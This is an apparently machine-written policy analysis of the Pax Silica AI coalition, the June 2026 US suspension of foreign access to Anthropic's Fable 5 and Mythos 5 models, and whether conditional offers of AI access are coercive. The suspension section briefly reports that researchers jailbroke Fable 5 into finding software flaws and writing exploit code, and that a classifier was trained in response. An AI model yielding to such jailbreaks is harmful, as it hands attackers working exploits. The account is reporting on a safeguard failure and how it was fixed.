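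The full text, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), mainly sets out what the signatories should protect. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge that are essential to AI supply chains and would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or economic leverage over the signatories. The signatories do not say who these actors are. Critical infrastructure includes ports, communications, energy systems and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

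This is narrower and somewhat clearer than the original declaration, but it still imposes no definite duty. For example, two governments could agree that a chipmaking machine is sensitive and disagree about whether to sell it to a Chinese factory. The signed agreement does not forbid members from joining a rival organisation, so it leaves out the condition in the August draft.

The benefits also remain vague. In the preamble, the signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but they do not say how anyone would obtain it. They resolve to create working groups, and the State Department proposed five, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs, and AI security and resilience. Three days later, *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report by the UAE's state news agency, WAM,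 still called the groups "proposed". The participants had discussed what they might deliver over the next six months.

A separate American rule had more legal force than the declaration. Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, reports that the Commerce Department released the rule on the same day to stop companies headquartered in China and other countries of concern from using advanced American chips in third countries' data centres. Such a rule could cause a data-centre operator in Singapore or the UAE to lose Chinese customers, whatever its government had signed. The United States can thus use export controls to impose some of the alignment that it only requests in its declarations.

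### Practice compared with the entente strategy

The offers differ from one another in what they give and ask, and most of them create few legal obligations.

| Offer | Benefit | What the recipient does | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | A larger chip quota | Aligns export controls and technology security with American policy | Bound exporters, but officials never enforced it |
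| Gulf deals, May 2025 | Chips and data centres | Invests in the United States and prevents diversion | Political agreements; sales still need licences |
| AI Exports Program, July 2025 | Financing for AI purchases | Buys an American package | An executive order, plus a contract for each deal |
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | A promise to try to give access, and joint investments | Cooperates on supply chains and security | Non-binding |
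| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | Cooperation on compute and investment | Supports light regulation | Symbolic |
| Draft letter, August 2026 | Continued membership of Pax Silica | Stays out of competing initiatives | An unsent draft, as far as anyone has shown |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Proposed working groups | Helps to protect technology and infrastructure | Non-binding |

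The United States has mostly asked countries to side with it by providing minerals, factories and investment and, increasingly, by avoiding China's institutions. It has not asked them to give up frontier AI. France's Mistral, for example, still develops its own models, and the Gulf deals would give recipients much more compute.

These offers are easier to accept than ones that require a promise to close a laboratory, but they also do less to slow a race. Kazakhstan's membership mainly gives the United States supplies that China might otherwise buy. One aim of the policy is to deprive China of resources, according to The Jerusalem Post, and China has not been invited to join.

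The United States also chooses its partners differently from how Amodei would. He would admit countries with weaker democratic records if they adopted safeguards against repression. Qatar, the UAE and Kazakhstan joined without accepting a condition on surveillance or civil liberties. Hereditary monarchs rule Qatar and the UAE, and international observers have never judged a Kazakh election fully democratic. Canada and Mexico, two democracies that border the United States, are not members. Bean notes that critics find the membership inconsistent for this reason.

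The American approach might still be a first step towards an entente, with cooperation on supply chains now and political standards added later. But countries that join without a standard on repression would later have to accept one or leave, and by then the coalition would depend on their minerals or money. They seem more likely to use that leverage to keep the standard out.

### What members have received

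The clearest benefits are chips, investment and a seat at meetings. It is much harder to show that Pax Silica produced them.

The United States authorised chip sales to the UAE's G42 in November 2025, two months before the UAE joined the coalition. Joining may have been one of the conditions, but the US and UAE governments had announced their chip deal in May, before the coalition existed. Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same authorisation on the same day as G42, under a separate bilateral deal.

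Kazakhstan's case is similar. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia's H200 chips, and it had to wait for an American licence before launching the first. That delay dates from 2024, so Pax Silica could not have ended it. The H200 was also not reserved for members. Four days before the coalition's launch, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the chip to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

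The larger benefit is a planned "Data Center Valley" at Ekibastuz, a Kazakh coal and power city. In June 2026, the month Kazakhstan joined, its government signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia. According to RUSI, the minister expects 100,000 chips and $10 billion of investment, and plans to open the first 186 megawatts in 2027. The 100,000 chips are twice the basic quota that the Diffusion Framework would have allowed, and they are much more powerful than H100s. The site is under construction, but most of the investment is still only planned, and Kazakhstan's cheap electricity would attract developers even if the country had not joined.

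Some of the United States' most useful AI came with no condition about alliances. Developers built Kazakhstan's two main Kazakh-language models on weights that Meta had published, and Kazakhstan would keep those models if it left Pax Silica.

Members can also take part in joint AI investments, and ten of them have helped shape a common definition of what needs protection. These may prove valuable, but a proposed working group does not yet provide a measurable benefit. Signing also did not secure lasting access to the most capable models. Foreign users lost access to Claude in June, the month of the summit. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports that Helberg did not answer its questions about Anthropic, but defended a careful approach to releasing advanced models as a way to protect America's friends from attack.

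## What did the June 2026 suspension of foreign access to Claude models show?

Foreign users lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Anthropic launched them on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Glasswing has partners in the United States and abroad.

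The June 2026 suspension is a useful test of whether foreigners can rely on remote access to American AI, although nobody had made them a binding promise of access.

### From the order to the reversal

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordering it not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it disobeyed, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order made no exception for Anthropic's own foreign employees or for allies, including Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

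Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available, the company said that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but he gave no evidence for this in the letter. Officials told Anthropic they were worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Some reports linked the order to a Chinese group that might have used the technique, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*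 (2026) cautions that this rests on anonymous sources.

Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, the order withheld from allies something they could have obtained from China. But Anthropic was defending its own product. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, told Congress in July that the decision followed the government's own evaluation. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments. Anthropic claims that the same center found its safeguards extraordinarily strong, both before and after the order. Both accounts could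 be true if officials decided that even very strong safeguards were not enough for this model.

A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, customers lost access three days after the release despite official approval.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, the exemption covered a list of organisations and their foreign employees. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* relays that the list had more than 100 American companies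 and agencies. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Listed American organisations |
| 1 July | The general public | American organisations, with foreign partners still to follow |

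The government lifted the restrictions on the condition that Anthropic look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. Lutnick kept the right to bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Foreign customers therefore got their access back through a bargain between an American company and its government, in which their own governments had no visible part.

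### The legal basis

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They are quick because they need no public consultation. Kessler told Congress that, unlike licence decisions, they also don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

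Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power. The second, in the Export Administration Regulations, allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. He used it to cover foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual grounds for concern, but calls a worldwide requirement on this basis unprecedented.

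Treating the use of a model over the internet as an export was also new. American export law covers sending a controlled item abroad and releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". A company that let a foreign engineer copy its model weights would probably be releasing technology, but a person who uses Fable 5 remotely receives only its answers, not its weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

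The government could have argued that a foreign laboratory might eventually obtain the technology from a model's answers alone through distillation, a practice Anthropic itself has often complained about. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this would probably fail, because the rules on deemed exports exclude the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release.

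Another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that a model's individual answers could count as technology if they contain information needed to make something already controlled. That would fit a model that wrote out instructions for a restricted weapon. It fits Lutnick's letter less well, because he restricted the models and did not identify any such answers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein still considered the government's authority plausible, and was more troubled by how little anyone knew of the facts. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his wider complaint that the United States has great power over frontier AI without a coherent legal standard for using it.

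On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick to explain that standard. Their letter (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) contained twelve questions, including whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had skipped a required public notice, and who would decide when access could resume.

### The lawsuit and the November rule

Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and has some Canadian developers working in Canada, sued on 23 June. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, it told the court that it had instantly lost the latest tool at the centre of its development and could not recover ground lost to competitors in the meantime. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the statute, and that the order restricted informational materials, which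 a separate sanctions law protects.

No judge ruled on whether the suspension was lawful. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. The government can therefore send a similar letter to another company without overcoming an adverse judgment. Kessler seemed comfortable leaving the question unresolved. Asked how the government could make AI companies cooperate with a voluntary scheme, he replied that they now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

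In November BIS wrote a general rule on remote access, but it covered chips in third countries' data centres, and the press release (BIS 2026) does not mention access to models. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also departs from BIS's earlier advice, under which a company that only rented out computing capacity was not exporting anything. Still, BIS published the November rule, allowed 60 days for comments and let shipments already on their way continue under the old terms for 30 days, whereas in June Anthropic and its customers had no published rule, comment period or transition period.

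The rule is less reassuring for Singapore. BIS announced it on 15 November, the day Singapore, a founding signatory of Pax Silica, signed the San Francisco Declaration. It requires sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS gave the risk of diversion as its reason and exempted many sales to American-owned buyers.

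### Who gets the best models first

The government had already begun to influence which customers got powerful models first. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for frontier models. Developers can show the government a model for up to 30 days before release, then work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in roughly this way on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5. At the government's request, it delayed the public launch and first gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite what the company considered optimal. Customers left out of the first group had to wait, but unlike Anthropic's customers, they did not lose a model they were already using.

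Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5. As of 30 June they no longer needed a licence, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to its broader set of domestic and international partners. A foreign bank or power company might therefore need Washington's informal approval even when the law did not require it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of the two models had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Delay matters more for a model that finds software flaws than for a translation tool, because defenders benefit most from such a model before attackers have something equally good.

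### What customers lost

Kohli (2026) wrote in an Indian opinion piece, *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, that businesses around the world had built their workflows on a model that vanished overnight. This is probably exaggerated, since few businesses rebuild their operations around a product in three days. Customers could also go back to Opus 4.8 or switch to GPT-5.5. Companies like Legion, which compete by having the newest model, had more to lose.

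The 19-day interruption was only about 5 percent of a year's service. That figure would be a fair measure of the damage if customers could plan for the interruption or use an older model for most of the work. It would greatly understate the damage to a hospital whose software ran only on the suspended model. The June order did not test that case because it did not cover older American models.

It is also unclear whether the suspension drove customers to Chinese models. The Next Web mentions paying customers going elsewhere, but gives no numbers and does not say where they went. The nearest substitutes were American, and Anthropic sold one of them. An increase in the use of Chinese models after June would prove little if their share had already been rising. Better evidence would be a rise above the earlier trend that began in mid-June, occurred mainly among customers who had used Fable 5,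 and continued after its return. A government choosing a supplier for ten years might react more strongly than a company choosing one for a month, but its choice would take much longer to show up in the figures.

### What the episode says about a promise

European lawmakers soon called the US government's power to cut off access a "kill switch". On this view, nothing important should depend on access that a government can end in one evening, by private letter and without warning its allies. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary who launched Pax Silica, disagrees. In The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026), he describes the suspension as brief curbs meant to keep infrastructure safe.

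The critics are right that the United States can cut off foreign access, because it did so. The episode is much weaker evidence about its motives, which are the subject of Helberg's defence. Suppose a recipient country thinks Washington is equally likely to be cautious, suspending access only in a security scare, or opportunistic, also suspending it to gain leverage. If a short suspension like this one has a 30 percent chance of occurring under a cautious government and a 40 percent chance under an opportunistic one, the recipient should raise its estimate that Washington is opportunistic from 50 to 57 percent. That estimate would have risen far more if the United States had refused to restore access until foreign governments made concessions, but it asked them for nothing.

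The quick reversal is fairly weak evidence about the future, partly because American customers had lost the models too. The executives who protested, the members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick and the company that sued all had their own reasons to want access back. If Anthropic learns to verify nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and fewer Americans would complain. Several outlets also attributed the reversal to fear that foreign competitors would catch up while a leading American model was frozen, although officials have not confirmed this. If the outlets were right, competition helped foreign customers in June, but those customers could not count on that help once the United States had a decisive lead.

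The cause may also have been specific to Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 it refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a national security blacklist. Some observers suspected that Lutnick had singled it out for that reason. Kessler denies that a phone call prompted the decision, and the limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that officials were worried about more than one company. But if the dispute contributed, foreign customers lost access partly because of a disagreement that didn't involve them.

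The United States did not break a promise to any country, since no treaty or contract between governments guaranteed access to Fable 5 and the Pax Silica declaration is non-binding. The episode therefore cannot show how Washington would treat a binding commitment, though one would at least have made a suspension more embarrassing. A statute requiring 90 days' notice would have made more difference. Officials and Anthropic settled the dispute in less than three weeks, so foreign users might never have lost access. But officials who believed that Chinese military intelligence was about to exploit the model would not have agreed to wait 90 days. Congress would probably have included an exception for emergencies, and Lutnick would probably have used it.

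## Are such offers coercive?

A government that can cut off access to AI can also demand something in return for continued access. Washington made no such demand in June 2026, but a conditional offer always contains one. Philosophers judge whether an offer is coercive by comparing it with a baseline, the situation the recipient would otherwise be in. They disagree about how to choose the baseline, so they can reach opposite conclusions about the same offer.

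### Threats, offers and baselines

A robber and a company selling an expensive drug could both say "your money or your life". This example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, shows that whether a proposal is a threat depends on what happens to a person who refuses to pay, not on its wording. The robber kills someone who would otherwise have lived, while the company leaves a patient as sick as before.

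In a 1969 essay, the American philosopher Robert Nozick based his account of coercion on the difference between threats and offers. A proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves the recipient worse off than in the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Otherwise it is an offer, and he thought offers do not normally coerce. He also held that a threat coerces only if it succeeds. On his account, if a country refuses and accepts the penalty, the coalition has tried to coerce it and failed.

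Some proposals reward acceptance and punish refusal. Philosophers call them "throffers". Under Nozick's comparison, they count as threats because refusing leaves the recipient worse off than before.

The word "expected" can mean what people predict or what they have a right to expect. Nozick imagined an owner who beats his slave every day and one day promises to skip the beating if the slave does an unpleasant task. The proposal is an offer compared with the beating the slave predicted, but a threat compared with what he has a right to expect, which is not to be beaten at all. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers, so he counts this proposal as a threat.

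In another of his cases, a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now also demands a disagreeable favour. The addict has no right to the drug but prefers the usual arrangement, so the demand is also a threat.

Preferences alone cannot determine whether a proposal is coercive. Most people would prefer free electricity, but a power company does not coerce them by cutting off those who don't pay. Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) relies on rights instead. It counts a proposal as coercive if the proposal threatens to make the recipient worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating their rights, and leaves them no reasonable choice but to give in. A threat to beat someone unless they sign a contract meets both conditions, while a threat of trivial harm meets only the first.

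### Blocking the alternative

Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, objects to defining coercion in terms of rights. He argues that coercion seems wrong because it takes away freedom, and that a definition that already assumes a wrong cannot explain this. He also thinks an offer can be coercive even when the recipient is glad to receive it.

Suppose a factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island and then offers him a miserable job there. The man accepts because he would otherwise starve. A second owner on the island, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, offers him an equally miserable job. Zimmerman thinks both owners exploit the man but only the kidnapper coerces him.

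He sets two conditions for a coercive offer. There must be a feasible alternative that the recipient would strongly prefer to its present situation, and the proposer must be preventing the recipient from reaching it. So someone who quietly buys up all the penicillin and charges a sick person an outrageous price is coercing the patient, while someone who charges that price for the only penicillin left after an accident destroyed the rest is merely exploiting the patient.

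The legal scholar Larry Alexander replied that this would make every offer coercive, because everyone would prefer to own all of society's wealth and other people prevent it. Zimmerman answered in *More on Coercive Wage Offers* that the proposer must prevent people from making or obtaining the alternative themselves, such as by smashing the boat that the stranded man is building or buying up all the timber on the island. Merely stopping people from taking your property does not count. Refusing a sale does count if the seller would normally sell but refuses in order to block the buyer's escape.

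### Exploitation and unfair exclusion

An offer can be unfair without being coercive. Suppose access to a model costs the coalition 1 to provide and is worth 10 to a poor country. The coalition asks for mining rights worth 9.5 to both sides, so the country gains 0.5 and the coalition gains 8.5. This is exploitation by Zimmerman's rough definition, because the coalition gets far more than the least it would have accepted, while the country gets hardly more than its own minimum.

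Some philosophers, such as Joan McGregor, would go further. She argues that a stronger party coerces a weaker one if it takes advantage of the weaker party's dependence and of its own influence over whether the weaker party suffers serious harm. On her view, the cause of the dependence doesn't matter. Many more AI offers would therefore count as coercive, including some made to countries that the coalition did nothing to impoverish.

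A country can be excluded from rule-making without receiving any offer, so exclusion is a different complaint from coercion. Ryan argues that rules are legitimate only if those who must follow them had some part in shaping them. He adds that many developing countries are especially exposed to biological and cyber risks, because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their infrastructure is poorly defended. Letting these countries help write the rules would answer his complaint, but a more generous offer would not.

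Wiaterek and Snoeij raise a possibility that would change the baseline. They think the word "sharing" may hide dependency and that talk of "benefits" seems to deny that the profits are rooted in extraction. If poorer countries' resources helped create those profits, these countries may already have a claim to part of them, and the coalition would be attaching conditions to something it partly owed them. Wiaterek and Snoeij do not show how large that claim would be.

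### Four versions of the AI offer

In the simplest case, the coalition offers a country something it has never had, such as cheap access to a frontier model, if the country adopts certain safety rules. A country that refuses stays as it was. This is an offer by Nozick's test, and Zimmerman would agree as long as the coalition is not blocking other suppliers.

On Wertheimer's account, whether an offer is coercive depends on the benefit. Few people would say that a government has a right to the best coding model, but a right to a cheap cure for a deadly disease is more plausible. If the dignity and equality that Amodei thinks everyone is owed include such a cure, withholding it from patients because of how their government votes at the United Nations leaves them worse off than they ought to be.

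The proposal looks more coercive when the country already relies on the benefit. Suppose its hospitals have used an American model for five years, and Washington says it will end access unless the country leaves a Chinese-led organisation. Nozick would call this a threat because Washington, like the addict's dealer, is adding a demand to an existing arrangement. Wertheimer would ask whether the country had a right to continued service. A contract guaranteeing ten years of access would give it that right. If the contract has expired, the supplier may be free not to renew it, however badly the hospitals need the model.

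Whether an offer is coercive also depends on the country's alternatives. Zimmerman notes that a seller who merely raises the price is making an unattractive proposal, not a coercive one, if the buyer can get a better price elsewhere. A country that could switch its hospitals to a published model within a week has little reason to give in. The exclusivity demand that American officials drafted in August 2026 has the same form, but few members had yet received much they could lose.

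Zimmerman's test matters most when the states that sell access also prevent the recipient from building its own AI. China, for example, could buy many more advanced chips if the coalition did not restrict their sale. Nvidia wants to sell them, so the American government is blocking a sale, not just declining to give something away. Offering China remote access would then be like offering people factory jobs after buying up the timber they could have used to work for themselves.

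The coalition could reply that it would lose its lead without its controls. Zimmerman would not accept this as a reason to call the alternative unfeasible. He takes the proposer's costs into account when the proposer merely fails to help, but not when it actively blocks the recipient. Otherwise a slave owner could call freeing a slave unfeasible because it would be expensive.

An individual member could reply that its own controls make no difference. If the Netherlands alone lifted its restrictions, China would still lack American chips. Zimmerman considers a similar reply from an employer in a competitive labour market, where the worker would face the same wage without that employer. He compares the employer's offer with a world in which no employer offers the capitalist wage, not one in which only that employer is missing. By the same reasoning, one should compare the coalition's offer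 with a world in which no member has controls, especially as Amodei wants members to coordinate them.

Most countries could not build frontier AI even with unlimited chips, so chip controls do not take that option away from them. But a country might only want a modest data centre to run published models in its own language, which is feasible in far more places. A chip ban that prevents this can coerce a country that would never have tried to build frontier AI.

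Nozick's test gives a less stable answer here. When the coalition first imposes the controls, the country expects to be able to buy chips, so a proposal to restore sales in exchange for a concession is a threat. After ten years the country expects no chips, and the same proposal looks like an offer. Wertheimer would ask whether the country has a right to buy chips from foreigners. If states may normally choose their trading partners, the country has no such right, and the proposal is not coercive on his account.

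The remaining version is backed by military superiority. If a coalition says it will attack a country unless the country closes its AI laboratory, the proposal is coercive under all three tests, provided the attack would be unlawful and the country did not already expect it. However, superior weapons alone do not make a threat. There must also be some indication that refusal could lead to attack. The United States has been stronger than Mexico for well over a century, and not every trade offer it makes to Mexico is coercive.

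Amodei's 2024 essay comes close to describing a threat of force, because adversaries who gave up competing would avoid a fight with a superior foe, though he may only have meant that they would no longer need an arms race. A promise to defend Taiwan if China invaded would also be a threat of force, but not a wrongful one on Wertheimer's account, since China has no right to invade. A threat to bomb Chinese data centres if Beijing kept training frontier models would be very different.

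| Version of the offer | Nozick | Wertheimer | Zimmerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| New benefit with a condition | Offer | Offer, unless the country had a right to the benefit | Not coercive if the coalition blocks no alternative |
| Continued access to something relied on | Threat | Threat if the country had a right to continued access | Coercive if it has no good substitute |
| Access sold by states that block the country's own AI | Threat at first, offer once the controls seem normal | Not coercive unless the controls violate a right | Coercive if the country could otherwise build or buy what it wants |
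| Benefits backed by a threat of attack | Threat | Coercive if the attack would be wrongful and the country cannot reasonably resist | Coercive |

The tests give different verdicts because one depends on the history of the relationship, another on what states owe one another, and the third on what the recipient could do if the coalition left it alone. Wertheimer allowed more than one baseline and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, thought the choice should depend on what is at issue in the claim. Zimmerman's test seems the most useful for a dispute over chips, because it is easier to investigate whether the controls block a feasible programme than to agree on a right to semiconductors.

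### How good is the defence?

Governments routinely attach conditions to benefits. The US federal government gives states highway money on condition that they pass particular laws, and lenders expect borrowing governments to change their budgets. If every such condition were coercive, most diplomacy would be too. A country that dislikes the terms of an offer can usually refuse it.

The fact that conditional offers are common is a weaker defence against a charge of coercion when the proposer holds a monopoly. A US state that loses federal highway money can raise its own taxes and build the road, but a country that loses access to the only capable models may have no substitute, possibly because of the coalition's own controls.

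The coalition can also say that its controls prevent danger, which might make a difference even by Zimmerman's test. He compares two prosecutors who charge a suspect with a serious crime and then offer a plea bargain. One thinks the charge is justified, while the other knows the case is weak and brings it only to frighten the suspect into a deal. Zimmerman thinks only the second coerces, although he is unsure whether intentions always matter. Similarly, a government that restricts chips because it fears AI-designed weapons is less open to the accusation of coercion than one that restricts them to have something to trade.

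The conditions for lifting the controls give some evidence of the motive. If inspections and secure data centres are enough to get chips, the government is probably worried about danger. If a country can get them by investing in American data centres or leaving a rival organisation, the controls are at least partly a bargaining tool. President Trump wanted a share of the revenue from H200 sales in China, which would not make the chips safer.

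A control may be both coercive and justified. Police coerce people to prevent violence, and Kant held that coercion can be legitimate when it stops someone from hindering the freedom of others. A supporter of the entente strategy could admit that some of its terms are coercive and argue that the alternative is worse. That argument would require evidence that the restricted chips are dangerous in the recipient's hands, and it would not justify withholding medicines.

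Amodei assures members that they would keep full authority over their own affairs, but this does not show that a state joins freely. Someone facing a robber also keeps the authority to decide whether to hand over the money. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that a promise made out of fear could be valid. If he was right, a government could make a fully sovereign and binding decision under severe pressure.

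### Making the outside less attractive

The defence that governments gain by accepting such offers depends on the situation their gains are measured against. Staying outside the coalition could become less attractive without harming outsiders, if members became richer while outsiders stayed the same. But Amodei also wants the coalition to make outsiders worse off than they would be with open trade, by denying them parts of the supply chain.

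Suppose a neutral country's present situation is worth 10 to it. Joining the coalition would bring benefits worth 14 but lose it 5 in trade with China, leaving 9, so it would refuse. If the coalition then denies chips to all outsiders, staying outside is worth only 7, and the country joins. Its government has consented, and the country is 2 better off than if it had refused, but it is 1 worse off than before the proposal. This is a throffer, an offer combined with a threat, so it counts as a threat under Nozick's test.

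The example assumes that the country would otherwise keep the 10. Amodei would probably say that without the coalition, an autocracy might gain the lead in AI and use it against weaker states. If that would leave the country with 6, joining at 9 is an improvement. Much of the disagreement about coercion is thus about what would happen if democracies did not form such a coalition, which nobody can check beforehand.

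Amodei is also unclear about whom the coalition would exclude. When introducing the plan, he speaks of denying the supply chain "to those outside it", but his first operating goal is to deny chips and chipmaking equipment "to adversaries". A neutral country such as Kenya or Brazil is outside the coalition but not an adversary. If the coalition excluded only adversaries, such a country could keep buying chips and would lose nothing by refusing to join. If it excluded all outsiders, it would penalize the country for staying neutral. Amodei could remove much of the objection by promising that neutral countries that prevent chips from being diverted may buy them on the same terms as before.

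### What international law prohibits

Under Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter. The article does not mention economic pressure. A group of mostly developing countries had wanted "force" to include it, but Western governments feared that states could then escape almost any unequal treaty by claiming they had signed under pressure.

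As a compromise, the conference adopted a separate declaration condemning the use of "military, political, or economic" pressure by one state to coerce another into concluding a treaty (United Nations, 1969). The conference attached the declaration to its Final Act rather than making it part of the Convention, so it does not make a treaty void. The declaration also does not define "coerce", so a government that relied on it would still have to say which baseline it was using.

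In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly recalled that states have a duty not to use economic or other coercion against another state's political independence. The International Court of Justice later had to decide how far such a duty reached in *Nicaragua v. United States*. Nicaragua complained that the United States had stopped economic aid, cut the quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 percent and imposed a trade embargo. Its lawyers accepted that some of these measures were lawful individually but argued that together they violated the principle of non-intervention.

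The International Court of Justice (1986) said it could not regard the economic measures Nicaragua complained of as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. In the same judgment it found, by twelve votes to three, that the United States had broken that rule by training, arming and financing the contra rebels. The Court did not exempt all economic measures from the rule. It said that intervention is unlawful when a state uses coercion over matters that other states may decide for themselves, including their foreign policy.

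The Court did hold the embargo unlawful on another ground, because it breached a treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation that the United States and Nicaragua had signed in 1956. The Court reasoned that a state may normally stop trading when it likes, unless it has promised otherwise.

A written commitment to provide AI access is valuable even though international courts can rarely force a powerful state to comply. If a treaty guaranteed a country access to chips or models, cutting off that access to win a concession could be illegal. Without such a treaty, the country would have little protection under the *Nicaragua* judgment. A treaty obtained by threatening an attack could be void under Article 52, but one obtained through export controls probably would not be. These rules would have little effect on a non-binding text such as the *Pax Silica Declaration*, because it is not a treaty.

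The judgment may not settle every future case. Sugar exports were important to Nicaragua, but its hospitals and power grid did not depend on an American service that Washington could switch off. A court might view a demand backed by such a shutdown differently, though no court has yet ruled on this.

### Does a government's consent settle the matter?

International law generally treats a government's consent as the country's consent, but the people affected may have had no say, particularly in an autocracy. Rulers might accept a data centre, use it to monitor dissidents and give the profits to their relatives. The coalition would then have helped the government coerce its citizens, even though the government accepted the offer freely.

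Rulers can also refuse an offer at their people's expense. Suppose the coalition offers a country a cheap cancer drug if its government limits AI surveillance. If the president prefers surveillance, patients go without the drug, even though they might gladly have accepted the condition. Conversely, pressuring an unwilling government to accept Amodei's ban on AI-powered repression could leave its citizens freer. Counting only the government's loss of choice would overlook the people the ban is meant to protect.

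An election or a vote in parliament makes consent more representative but does not make the choice freer. If a country faces an unlawful attack unless it signs, even a unanimous vote in favour shows only that everyone prefers signing to being attacked.

A later government might therefore ask to be released from a deal its predecessor made under pressure. Zimmerman thinks that a drowning man who promises his life savings to a rescuer is probably not morally bound by the promise, even if the rescuer did not push him into the water. The law is stricter, because Article 52 does not void a bad bargain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that rules on when to excuse people who yield to coercion can change how rewarding coercion is. If governments could easily renounce coerced deals, the coalition would gain less by pressing for them, but poor countries would also find it harder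 to make credible promises.

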